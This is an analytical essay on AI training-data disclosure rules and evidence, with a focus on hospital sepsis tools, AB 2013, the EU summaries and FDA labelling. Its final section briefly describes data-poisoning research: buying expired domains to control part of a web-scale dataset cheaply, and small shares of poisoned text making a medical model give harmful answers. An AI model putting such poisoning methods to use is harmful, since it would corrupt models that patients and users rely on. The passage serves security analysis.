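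HTI-1's design made this confusion more likely. It put the attributes inside the software for users to see, as if they were meant for staff at work. A committee choosing between two companies' products would want to see the attributes of both before signing a contract, but at that point it might have access to neither. The design worked better for a committee whose hospital already owned the record software and was deciding whether to activate one of its tools, as hospitals often do with Epic's sepsis model.

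Craige would have kept the attributes but changed how developers deliver them. Each description would be machine-readable, carry a version number and be available through a standard software interface, so that hospital committees, insurers and accreditation bodies could check it continuously. If a developer retrained a tool on new records, a hospital's software could detect the change and alert someone to test the tool again. That person would still need the expertise to run the test, but wouldn't have to keep checking a page that rarely changes.

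### What hospitals can do now

After 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and requiring a new set with each update. Because the list is public and the Duke template is free, a small clinic can copy the questions, but a large developer may refuse to answer them for one customer. Some developers may keep the pages they have built, since removing them would take work and could annoy customers, but they will no longer have to keep them accurate to stay certified.

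Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to monitor tools themselves and record how often staff overrule them. It cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share to 84%, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. Those figures became public only because an advocacy group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued for the records.

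## Do deployers read and use model documentation?

Even an exact count of readers would not have settled the argument over the US source attributes. A hospital committee can open a description of training data without understanding it, understand it without changing its plans, and change its plans without making patients safer. Research on documentation often blurs these outcomes, but someone studying the first sepsis tool could measure each of them separately:

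| Outcome | What the researcher would measure |
|---|---|
| Opening the document | How many committee members looked at the description |
| Understanding it | How many could say that some alerts would come after treatment had begun |
| Changing a decision | Whether the hospital tested, adjusted or rejected a tool it would otherwise have switched on |
| Reducing harm | Missed infections, late treatment and deaths, compared with similar hospitals that had no description |

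Winecoff and Bogen found 21 studies with evidence about how documentation works in practice, none published after 2024. About half studied practitioners in controlled settings, six studied people doing their normal jobs, and most of the rest examined documents that developers had published. Many of the participants were engineers and designers who build AI products, and few resembled the members of a hospital's purchasing committee.

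The findings are mostly about how people write, read, understand and discuss documents. A 2022 study of Wikipedia communities by Hong Shen and colleagues came closest to measuring decisions. Participants used a documentation exercise to weigh the trade-offs in an AI tool, and made better-informed choices about its design. But they were helping to shape the tool, which a hospital buying finished software can't do. Winecoff and Bogen report no study showing that a document led to fewer injured patients or wrongly rejected applicants.

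### Who opens it

People usually read a description of training data if they are handed it and paid to work on the problem. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 people who work with machine learning, including eight students, to plan a project for an imaginary jewellery chain that wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, recognise repeat thieves and eventually predict suspicious behaviour. Everyone received a sample of 171 photographs, and 11 people, chosen at random, also received a datasheet describing the data. They had about 25 minutes and talked aloud as they worked. Ten of the 11 read at least part of the datasheet.

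That rate probably overstates what happens at work, where nobody sets aside 25 minutes for reading documentation. Winecoff and Bogen describe research in which many practitioners skimmed the documentation and then arranged a meeting to ask questions. Designers often preferred talking to a data scientist to reading what they had written. Asking works well inside one company, but a hospital or bank usually can't call the engineers who built the product, so it depends more on the document than the people in those studies did.

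An analyst in another experiment said, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds", if finding the right information took a lot of effort. Readers of long instructions may therefore give up before they reach the page on training data, even if they meant to look for it.

The stakes seem to affect how carefully people read. In interviews by Anik and Bunt (2021), all 27 participants wanted information about training data for systems that make life-changing decisions, such as who gets bail. Most saw no need for it in a system that recommends videos. Eleven said the importance of a system would affect how closely they looked. People may not do what they say they would, but these answers suggest that a hospital would be more willing to read about a sepsis alert than about a scheduling tool.

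### Who understands it

Many people who use AI at work struggle with a standard model card. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues recruited 20 analysts from industries such as finance, insurance and retail. All used AI models in their jobs, but none had a degree in statistics, computer science or machine learning. They read the card for a sentiment analysis model, which labels text as positive or negative.

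Almost half of them could not correctly say what the model did. Four thought it sorted text into general categories, and one mistook the training dataset's name for the model's. Three others answered correctly but weren't sure. A reader who confuses a model with its training data is unlikely to understand how a gap in that data could affect patients.

The analysts then tried a redesigned card that had the model's purpose at the top, put technical details behind a click, defined its terms and flagged results based on very few examples. The analysts could also type in their own sentences and see how the model labelled them. Eighteen of the 20 found this version easier to read and understand.

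Crisan and colleagues showed everyone the standard card first, so some of the improvement may have come from already knowing the model. But the analysts' comments suggest that specific changes also helped, including clearer language, a better layout and the chance to try examples. Several of these changes would work equally well in a printed manual. The redesign helped less with questions of ethics and safety. Only four analysts thought the sample sentences about sensitive groups could start a useful discussion, and one had read "bias" as a technical term unrelated to discrimination.

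#### Readers who understand the facts but draw the wrong conclusion

Anik and Bunt got more encouraging results by explaining the data in plain questions and charts. According to Anik's project page, *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, the participants were nine machine learning experts, eight people with some technical background and ten beginners. They read about four systems, one each for recommending bail decisions, recommending university admissions, recognising facial expressions and identifying speakers by voice. The charts showed fairly balanced data for some systems and obvious problems for others.

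Readers trusted a system less when its data had problems. On a scale from 6 to 42, the median trust score was 31 for balanced data and 26.5 for problem data. Fairness ratings also fell, from 22.5 to 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28. Beginners and experts gave similar answers. Nearly all the beginners called the material easy, though some experts had worried that ordinary people would find it too difficult.

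But the participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether their conclusions about the systems were correct. Two-thirds of them said the demographic mix of the training data was the most influential information, but the experiments on X-rays and skin images showed that a group's share of the data is often a poor guide to how well a system works for that group. One beginner cared most about sample size and said nothing else mattered without a good amount of data. Epic's first sepsis model, with its 400,000 patient encounters, would have looked excellent by that standard.

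Five of the 27 trusted the systems more because an explanation existed, whatever it contained. Penn State describes a related experiment in which people learned how carefully workers had labelled a system's training images. People trusted the system more when they learned the labelling was high-quality, and they kept some of that trust when the system then showed signs of bias. Accurate documentation of careful labelling could therefore make a hospital slower to react when its own results are bad.

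#### Noticing an imbalance

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, S. Shyam Sundar and Eunchae Jang tested whether people notice a problem in training data when nobody points it out. They ran three experiments with 769 people, using a prototype that judged whether a face looked happy or sad. Participants saw sample photographs that had supposedly trained it. In one version, the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black, so the system could have learned to treat race as a sign of sadness.

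Most people did not notice bias in the photographs themselves. They judged the system to be biased mainly when they saw it make more mistakes on one racial group. Black participants were more likely to suspect a problem, especially when the sad faces were Black, according to Penn State.

These results seem to contradict Anik and Bunt's, in which 12 of 27 participants said the demographic charts gave them a clear picture of possible biases. But Anik and Bunt told people to study the explanation and showed the imbalance in a bar chart, whereas Chen, Sundar and Jang left people to notice a pattern in a set of faces. Deployers reading instructions are somewhere in between, because they get a written statement such as "onset dated from the first order for antibiotics" but have to work out for themselves that it matters.

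The experiment with faces also supports Castro's preference for performance disclosure, at least for readers without specialist training. People who missed an obvious flaw in the data could recognise unequal error rates. A table of missed cases by age group is easier to interpret than a table of patients by age group, because readers don't have to work out how the data affects performance.

Specialists notice different things depending on their field. Winecoff and Bogen describe work on a documentation format for health data in which machine learning experts focused on what the dataset contained, while health care experts focused on how doctors had made the diagnoses and how the data had been collected. A sepsis specialist might question billing codes that a data scientist passed over.

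### Who decides differently

Boyd's datasheet helped people notice ethical problems but did less to help them decide what to do. The photographs contained deliberate flaws. About 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people, and the datasheet described their source as heavily male and white. Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. When an interviewer then asked directly about ethical or legal problems, nearly everyone in both groups could name one.

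With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five (Fisher's exact test). The transcripts are more persuasive than the totals. Four people raised their first concern while reading the datasheet. Another had been joking that most of the datasheet didn't matter, but began to feel uncomfortable about the project after reading that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs.

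Winecoff and Bogen note that participants in Boyd's study struggled to form a plan of action with or without a datasheet. Boyd didn't expect many firm decisions because the session was short. A hospital committee has more time to decide but fewer options because, unlike an engineer who can collect different photographs, it can't change the data a finished tool was trained on.

#### Choosing between two models

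In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) measured decisions more directly. They asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two AI models for a task at a media company, such as transcribing speech for subtitles. Each participant then read about a real failure of a similar system, read a document about the two models' risks, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice, with different pairs of models. Once, the document came from the model cards written by the models' developers, and once it was a structured report that listed risks, the uses they affected and possible remedies.

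Developers changed their choice 82% of the time after reading the structured report and 76% of the time after reading the original cards. Designers changed theirs 70% and 62% of the time, while media professionals did not change theirs more often after the structured report. Three of the researchers scored the participants' written reasons and gave developers and designers higher scores after the structured report. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices after reading either kind of document.

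These are large changes of mind, but the documents were not the only cause. Participants had just read about an embarrassing failure, in one case a system that invented violent language during pauses in speech, and the researchers had invited them to reconsider. Neither model in each pair was clearly better, so changing one's mind was not necessarily an improvement. The reports also covered risks of every kind, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a description of training data would have alone.

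#### Why more downloads don't mean safer use

Field experiments on documentation are rare, but *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) includes one on Hugging Face as part of a study of 32,111 model cards. Fewer than half the models on the platform had a card in October 2022, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About three-quarters of the cards had a section on training, while only 17% had one on limitations. The training sections often covered technical settings. About a third of them discussed the training data, which is roughly a quarter of all cards.

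For the experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write and ran to almost 600 words. Liang and colleagues compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that they left alone. The estimated effect of a card is the difference between the two changes:

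effect = (change for models with new cards) − (change for models left alone)

The employee added the cards in two batches. Downloads of the 26 models in the November 7 batch rose by 2.2%, but downloads of the models left alone rose by 2.4%, so the estimated effect was about zero. Downloads of the 16 models added a week later rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%, while the comparison group showed no clear change.

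With so few models, a handful that happened to become popular could have produced much of the 29%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but this doesn't convincingly explain the difference, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads.

Even a reliable rise in downloads would be weak evidence of improved safety. Suppose people download a model 100 times a week, and 20 of those downloads are for purposes it handles badly. A good model card might deter 15 of those 20 and attract five new users with suitable projects. Total downloads would fall by 10% and unsuitable ones by 75%. A card that worked only as an advertisement might raise every kind of download by 29%. It would look better than the good card if judged by downloads, but unsuitable downloads would rise from 20 to about 26.

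Firms that build on general-purpose models don't appear to choose them for good documentation either, at least among models popular enough for firms to consider. Among the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's downloads and how much its documentation covered safety and governance. The developer's identity was a much better predictor. Liang and colleagues found that the 100 most popular models had longer model cards than average, but their comparison group was tens of thousands of obscure models, many of them probably hobby projects.

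#### Clinicians and hospitals

A doctor reading an individual prediction may not be able to use information about the model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with breathing trouble. Some saw predictions from a deliberately flawed model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The flawed predictions cut the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to about 62%. Adding an image that showed which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on raised accuracy only to 64%, a gain that could be due to chance.

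The clinicians mostly couldn't use the clue to the fault that those images gave them. The images weren't descriptions of training data, and a plain sentence about the flaw might have worked better. Still, the finding supports giving the information to whoever decides whether to adopt the tool, as some commenters on the US rule recommended.

There is less research on what purchasing committees do with documents than on what doctors and engineers say about them. One starting point is *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* by Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), which analysed a 2023 survey covering 2,425 hospitals. Among the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to do so.

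The survey predates the US disclosure rule, so it shows how many hospitals could have started testing because of a description of the training data, but not whether any did.

### Warnings, manuals and safety data sheets

Older products have been studied for much longer, and some of the studies measured harm. *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (1997), by Eli Cox and colleagues, pooled experiments that compared people using a product with and without a warning, and found that warnings made safe behaviour more common. *Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels* (2004), by Jennifer Argo and Kelley Main, examined attention, comprehension, recall, judgement and compliance separately. A design that attracts attention doesn't necessarily improve compliance, which depends partly on how much effort it takes. In one experiment, people mixing chemicals were far more likely to put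 on a mask and gloves when the equipment was within easy reach.

Acting on a disclosed gap in training data takes a lot of work for a hospital. Testing a sepsis tool on past patients requires staff, records and weeks of work, whereas putting on gloves takes seconds. Evidence from consumer products suggests that an instruction to "validate locally" would have a weak effect unless the developer also made the test easier, perhaps by supplying software that runs it on the hospital's own records.

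People are less likely to read manuals than warnings. *Life Is Too Short to RTFM* (Blackler et al., 2016) surveyed 170 people over seven years and found that most didn't read the manuals for their household and personal products. More educated people were less likely to read them, so a deployer shouldn't assume that its expert staff will read documentation most carefully.

#### A compulsory document for workplaces

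The closest older equivalent to training data disclosure is the safety data sheet. Suppliers of hazardous chemicals must give workplaces that buy them a sheet listing the dangerous ingredients, the harm they can do and the precautions to take. Anne-Marie Nicol and colleagues reviewed the research in *Accuracy, Comprehensibility, and Use of Material Safety Data Sheets* (2008). Most studies of accuracy found sheets that left out chemicals in the product, including some known to cause cancer or allergies. Workers found the language difficult, and many didn't know about the sheets or didn't use them.

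This is discouraging for supporters of the duty, because a safety data sheet has two advantages over a description of training data. It states the hazard as well as the ingredient, and a laboratory can check it by analysing the product. But Nicol and colleagues focused largely on workers who handle chemicals. If a company's safety officer reads a sheet once and buys better ventilation, that could protect hundreds of people who never see the sheet, and surveys of workers would miss this benefit.

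#### When the reader is a professional

Drug warnings are a better test of how doctors respond. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications* (Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of the FDA's safety messages. Some messages had strong and immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none. Warnings about particular groups of patients sometimes also reduced prescribing to people outside those groups.

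A warning can change prescribing without helping patients, so a fall in prescriptions isn't enough to show that it worked. The FDA warned in 2003 and 2004 that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people. *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior* (Lu et al., 2014) estimated that antidepressant use among adolescents then fell by 31% relative to the previous trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs, a proxy for suicide attempts, rose by about 22%. Critics objected that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, and the number of suicides didn't change significantly.

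A description of training data could have a similar side effect. A hospital might switch off the tool on its geriatric ward after reading that only 4% of the training patients were over 80. If the tool had been working well there and nothing replaced it, staff would recognise some infections later than before.

Surgical checklists have produced some of the best results for any short document. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which a surgical team reads aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a test of it at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

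Other hospitals didn't always repeat this success. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted checklists, when the province required them to report publicly on their use. The hospitals reported very high compliance, but the death rate only fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. One possible reason is that some teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Another is that Ontario's hospitals were already safer than several of those in the original trial, so there was less to improve.

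#### Where the comparisons break down

Consumer studies could underestimate or overestimate how well documentation works for professionals. A bank's purchasing committee has more time and expertise than a consumer, and deployers of high-risk systems in the EU will have a legal duty to follow the instructions. But each committee member may assume that a colleague has read the section on data. The committee also reads the documentation months before the first loan decision, and the risk falls on applicants, whereas a consumer reads a warning alone, usually just before using the product, and bears the risk personally.

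Safety data sheets and drug warnings also name a known hazard, whereas readers of a bare list of facts about training data would have to infer the hazards themselves. Such a list would therefore probably be no more effective than those documents.

### What makes a document more likely to be used

Unlike most model cards, the surgical checklist comes just before an action the team can still change, assigns roles to particular people, requires the team to respond aloud, and has items short enough to understand at once. Developers could use all of these features in a description of training data, though nobody has yet tested the combination on organisations that buy AI.

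The timing of documentation matters because a decision is harder to reverse once a hospital has paid for a tool and trained its staff. Buyers need some facts before they sign a contract, so a manual that arrives with the finished installation is too late for at least that purpose. Other facts are more useful when staff set the alert threshold or when the developer retrains the model.

The document should also name its reader. Winecoff and Bogen argue that people act on documentation when it matches both their job and their authority. A compliance officer can't change an alert threshold, and a data scientist usually can't cancel a contract. Addressing the document to "the head of the sepsis programme" rather than "the hospital" makes it clear who has failed to respond.

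Requiring a decision helps the organisation check whether the documentation has been read. The committee could be required to record whether it will test the tool, restrict it or accept the risk, and why. Winecoff and Bogen suggest a version of this for companies' internal documents, in which certain answers on a standard form automatically trigger a review, but they warn that automatic rules can oversimplify some risks and overlook others. Ontario's experience supports requiring a written explanation, since people can easily tick a box without thinking.

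Finally, the developer should state what a fact means for the tool's users. Crisan and colleagues found that readers needed help understanding even a model's basic purpose, and Chen, Sundar and Jang found that most of their participants missed a plainly visible imbalance. If the developer doesn't know the consequence, it can at least say that nobody has tested the tool in the relevant conditions.

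The invented entries below apply all of this to a sepsis tool:

| Fact about the data | What it means | Reader | Decision to record, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| We dated the onset of sepsis from the first order for antibiotics | Some alerts will come after treatment has begun | Head of the sepsis programme | Before switching on alerts: test their timing on past patients, or explain why not |
| 4% of patients were over 80, and we have no separate results for them | Nobody knows how often the tool misses infections in this group | Lead geriatrician | Before use on the geriatric ward: test it, leave it off or accept the risk |
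| The records end in May 2023 | The tool has not learned from later changes in care or record-keeping | Head of clinical data | At each yearly review: keep or reset the alert threshold |

A developer with several hundred hospital customers could find out whether such a page works by sending it to a randomly chosen half of them and an ordinary description of the same data to the other half. It could then count how many in each group ran a local test before switching the tool on. If 61% would have tested anyway, as in the 2023 survey, and the page raised that to 75%, the developer would need about 175 hospitals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer could also use the same groups to compare patient outcomes, though that would take longer.

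## What developers publish when disclosure is compulsory, and what it costs

A trial like that depends on developers being willing to write the page. California has required developers of generative AI to publish descriptions of their training data since January 2026, and the EU has required public summaries from developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. These disclosures are the best evidence so far of how companies describe their data when they have no choice. Little of it would help a hospital decide whether to trust a tool, partly because lawmakers intended the disclosures for other readers.

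### What developers disclose without a duty

Figures that Liang and colleagues collected in October 2022 imply that fewer than one in eight models on Hugging Face came with a description of their training data.

Among datasets on the same platform, only the popular ones have better documentation. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards. Among the 100 most-downloaded datasets, 86% had a card that covered every section Hugging Face suggests, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Card authors wrote least about what users should consider before relying on the data, such as its biases and limitations, which a deployer would most want to read.

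The largest developers have become more secretive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores the developers of well-known general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and Orr notes that their scores were especially low on how they acquire data and on its properties.

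Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions about data acquisition and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. IBM's score shows that a developer can answer most of the questions and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other companies, whose purchasing departments may ask for more information than the users of a free chatbot do.

Some developers would struggle to fully account for their training data even if they wanted to. Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets for *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, with error rates above 50%. A disclosure law can't recover unrecorded facts, but it gives developers a reason to record them from then on.

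### California's 12 topics

AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. It covers generative AI systems available to Californians and released since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The summary must address at least 12 topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from a court order. They fall into four rough groups:

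- the data itself: its sources or owners, the types of data points, and their number, which can be a range;
- its legal status: whether it includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- its preparation and use: how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data;
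- its dates: when the developer or others collected it, and when the developer first used it.

A third of the statute's topics concern legal status. None covers languages, although a rough list of them would be one of the more useful facts about a general-purpose model. For labelled data, the statute defines "types of data points" as the types of labels used, so a developer could comply by writing "sepsis" and "no sepsis" without explaining how anyone decided which patients had sepsis.

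The law doesn't say how detailed a high-level summary must be. California's Attorney General had issued no guidance on this when the law took effect (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). Companies therefore had to guess the minimum detail that would comply.

AB 2013 wouldn't cover Epic's sepsis tools, because they predict a risk and don't generate text or images. It also wouldn't cover many generative tools made for hospitals, because it defines developers as those who make systems for members of the public, which excludes a hospital's medical staff. A chatbot that anyone can use is covered, even when a doctor uses it.

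The law does apply to companies further down the supply chain. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) says it extends to companies that fine-tune or substantially modify a model, meaning that they train it further or change what it can do. A firm that adapted a general-purpose model to give the public medical advice would have to publish its own summary. There is no exemption for small companies or for models whose parameters anyone can download, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

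### One company's disclosure and a hospital's questions

OpenAI's disclosure is a short document that covers its systems together. It lists "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Suppose a hospital wants to use an OpenAI model to read nurses' notes and flag patients who might have sepsis. The table pairs the hospital's questions with the nearest topic in the law and OpenAI's answer, as Shen and colleagues and Popular AI describe it.

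| The hospital's question | Nearest topic in AB 2013 | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model learn from medical records, and whose? | Sources or owners | Public, partners', users' and trainers' data, and synthetic data |
| Who decided which patients had sepsis, and how? | Types of labels | Human trainers supplied some of the data |
| How old are the records? | Collection period | Collection began around 2018 |
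| How many patients were over 80? | Number of data points | No figure for any group of patients |
| What did the developer remove? | Cleaning and its purpose | Steps to reduce the amount of personal information |
| Did the model learn from another model? | Synthetic data | It used synthetic data |

None of these answers would change what the hospital does next. The date comes closest to being useful, but the hospital needs to know when the data ends, and OpenAI gives cut-off dates for particular models elsewhere, in its developer documentation. The hospital would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred old notes.

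The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since a model trained on much of the public internet has no table of patients to disclose. But a developer could still say, in one paragraph, whether it bought medical records, whether doctors graded the model's medical answers and which countries' guidelines the doctors followed. A hospital in another country could act on the information about guidelines.

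Other companies did much the same. Shen and colleagues report that Google published one brief statement for all its generative services, from advertising to YouTube. In it, Google says the datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail of the three companies and tried to address every topic, including some information on how it acquired and processed data. Shen and colleagues still found none of the three disclosures specific enough to change how companies handle training data.

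### How the wording became weaker

AB 2013 began as a more demanding bill. Shen and colleagues trace its passage through the California legislature in 2024, when industry groups objected that its terms were vague, that compliance might not be technically feasible and that it protected trade secrets too little. Legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", let developers give the number of data points as a range and limited the bill to generative AI.

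That last change removed many of the systems that had worried the bill's supporters. The California Labor Federation had backed the bill because employers might use AI to hire people and judge their performance, and much of the software that does this ranks or scores people without generating anything. The law California passed covers a program that writes birthday poems but not one that scores a patient's risk of sepsis. Opponents had argued that only high-risk AI should have to meet the standard, and a law restricted in that way would have been closer to a safety measure.

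This history helps explain the specification gap between AB 2013's purpose and its list of topics. The legislature wanted one document to inform consumers, reduce bias, limit false answers and ease disputes over privacy and copyright. Shen and colleagues recommend choosing one clear goal and working out which facts it requires. For the sepsis tool, that would mean first asking what a hospital could do differently, and then writing the list.

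### Who checks the summaries

Shen and colleagues describe two further gaps. One is the enforcement gap, between what the law requires and what anyone checks. They point out that the US government has poorly policed nutrition labels, which advocates of AI documentation often use as a model. In 1994 the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two injunctions over misleading labels. Nutrition labels are also far easier to check than descriptions of training data, since a laboratory can measure vitamin C.

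AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. It would probably be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state seek up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues contrast this with the EU's much larger fines, but the gap could be smaller than it looks, depending on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants. Nobody yet knows whether a missing summary would count as one violation or as one for every Californian who used the product.

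Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law. Private lawsuits are less likely to help. A person can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money because of the violation, and a novelist would have trouble showing that the loss came from the missing summary rather than from the copying of the novel.

Full compliance can also cost a developer more than withholding information, because copyright damages could far exceed the penalty for a poor summary. Describing patients' records carries much less copyright risk, so vague public summaries don't prove that developers would be equally vague in a manual for hospitals.

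The impact gap is the gap between disclosure and any change in what companies do. Shen and colleagues give the example of sesame, which US law added to the allergens that food labels must declare. More products then listed sesame, because a company was less likely to face a penalty for declaring it needlessly than for leaving it out. Google's "may include" wording has a similar effect. It is almost certainly true and protects the company from an accusation of concealment, but it doesn't help a reader tell one dataset from another.

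Even a reader who understands a disclosure may have no better product to buy. If every good language model was trained on most of the public internet, customers can't punish a developer for this by switching to a competitor. Deployers of specialised tools may have more choice, because a hospital can sometimes choose between two sepsis models trained on different patients, or use neither.

### What the European template produced

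The EU's public summary avoids some of California's mistakes. Every developer must answer the same questions in a template, and the Commission can fine those who don't. Researchers in Dublin and at the Mozilla Foundation developed a way to grade the summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They noted that no earlier study had offered guidance on publishing or judging one.

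Dick Blankvoort, Harshvardhan Pandit and Maximilian Gahntz reported in Tech Policy Press in March 2026 finding only five training data summaries to assess, mostly from the open-source community. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public-interest model, got top marks throughout, and the one for Hugging Face's SmolLM also clearly met the standard.

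Seven months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two on training data in other documents. The researchers suspected that the companies were taking advantage of a delay in enforcement, since the Commission couldn't impose fines until August 2026. If so, the results show how companies behave under a duty without penalties, and the first summaries written under threat of a fine will be a better test of the law.

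The four that passed weaken the argument that a summary is too hard to write, because small research teams managed it. They don't refute the argument that publishing one is too risky, because open-source developers have usually already decided to show their data and have few secrets to protect.

A good grade also doesn't show that a deployer could use the summary, because the framework measures how well a document serves transparency, accountability and people's rights, in line with the purpose of the EU duty. A hospital could read a summary with top marks and still not know whether any doctor had checked the model's medical answers.

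### Medical devices

The FDA has more expertise and more power than any office that enforces AB 2013. It reviews many AI tools before companies can sell them, and it publishes a summary of each decision. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), John Lin and colleagues read the summaries for 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Of those summaries, 53.3% didn't give the number of cases in the training data, and 95.5% had no demographic information.

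*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, also from 2025, scored the summaries for 1,012 devices on 17 points, such as where the data came from and how well the device worked. The average score was 3.3. Scores were 0.88 points higher after 2021, when the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and Britain published voluntary principles for good practice in machine learning, including clear information for users. The principles seem to have had some effect, although other changes over the same period might explain the increase.

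The FDA's reviewers see far more than the public summary contains. Hospitals may also know more than these figures suggest, because a manufacturer may put more in the manual than the agency puts on its website. But a hospital comparing products before it buys will often have only the public summary.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, that would give hospitals much more information. It recommends that a device's labelling, which includes its instructions, describe the development data: its sources, the study sites, the sample size, patients' demographic characteristics, and how experts established the correct answer for each case. The last item is the one missing from the US source attributes, and it would have covered the billing codes used to develop the first sepsis tool. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers,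 even in final form, but they often follow it because departing from it can slow a review.

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool made by Prenosis and authorised by the FDA in April 2024, shows that a commercial developer can publicly describe its training data in detail. A paper in *NEJM AI* that year reported that the developers built the tool on data from 2,366 patients with suspected infection and tested it on two further groups of 393 and 698. The data came from five US hospitals between 2017 and 2022, and sepsis was defined by the clinical Sepsis-3 standard. A hospital could compare each of these facts with its own records. Prenosis had a commercial reason to publish, because a journal article helps to sell a medical product. A company with less flattering data might not have published.

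### The decisions behind the data

Orr argues that summaries of training data, even those that list every dataset, leave out the decisions that shaped the data. People build datasets by trial and error, and an early choice can affect everything that follows. The documentation presents this process as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers can't see that anyone could have chosen differently. Orr calls such disclosures "transparency theater", a phrase borrowed from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

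This objection applies only partly to AB 2013, because two of its 12 topics require developers to give reasons. They must explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned them. In practice, developers have covered these topics as generally as the others. "We filter data to improve quality" gives a reason but doesn't identify what the developer counted as poor quality.

Often the most useful thing a developer can disclose to a deployer is an option it rejected. Suppose the sepsis tool's manual said, "We considered a clinical definition of sepsis but used billing records, because two of the three health systems had incomplete laboratory data." The hospital would learn that a better label existed and that the developer gave it up for convenience. It could then test the tool by comparing the alerts with the clinical definition on its own complete records.

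If developers had to give reasons for their decisions about a dataset, they could choose flattering ones after the event, and outsiders would find these even harder to check than numbers. Recording decisions as the team makes them would help, because an authority could later compare the manual with the notes. A dataset's full history would be far too long for a manual, which should include only the few decisions that could affect how the tool works for a particular deployer.

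### Security, privacy and expense

Security is the weakest objection to describing the training data of a tool like Epic's. The worry, which has some basis for models trained on the web, is that attackers could use a list of sources to choose where to plant false material. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that some web addresses in public image datasets had expired and were for sale. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60. That is ten times the share of false text that Alber and colleagues needed to make a medical model give harmful answers, although the experiments involved different kinds of model.

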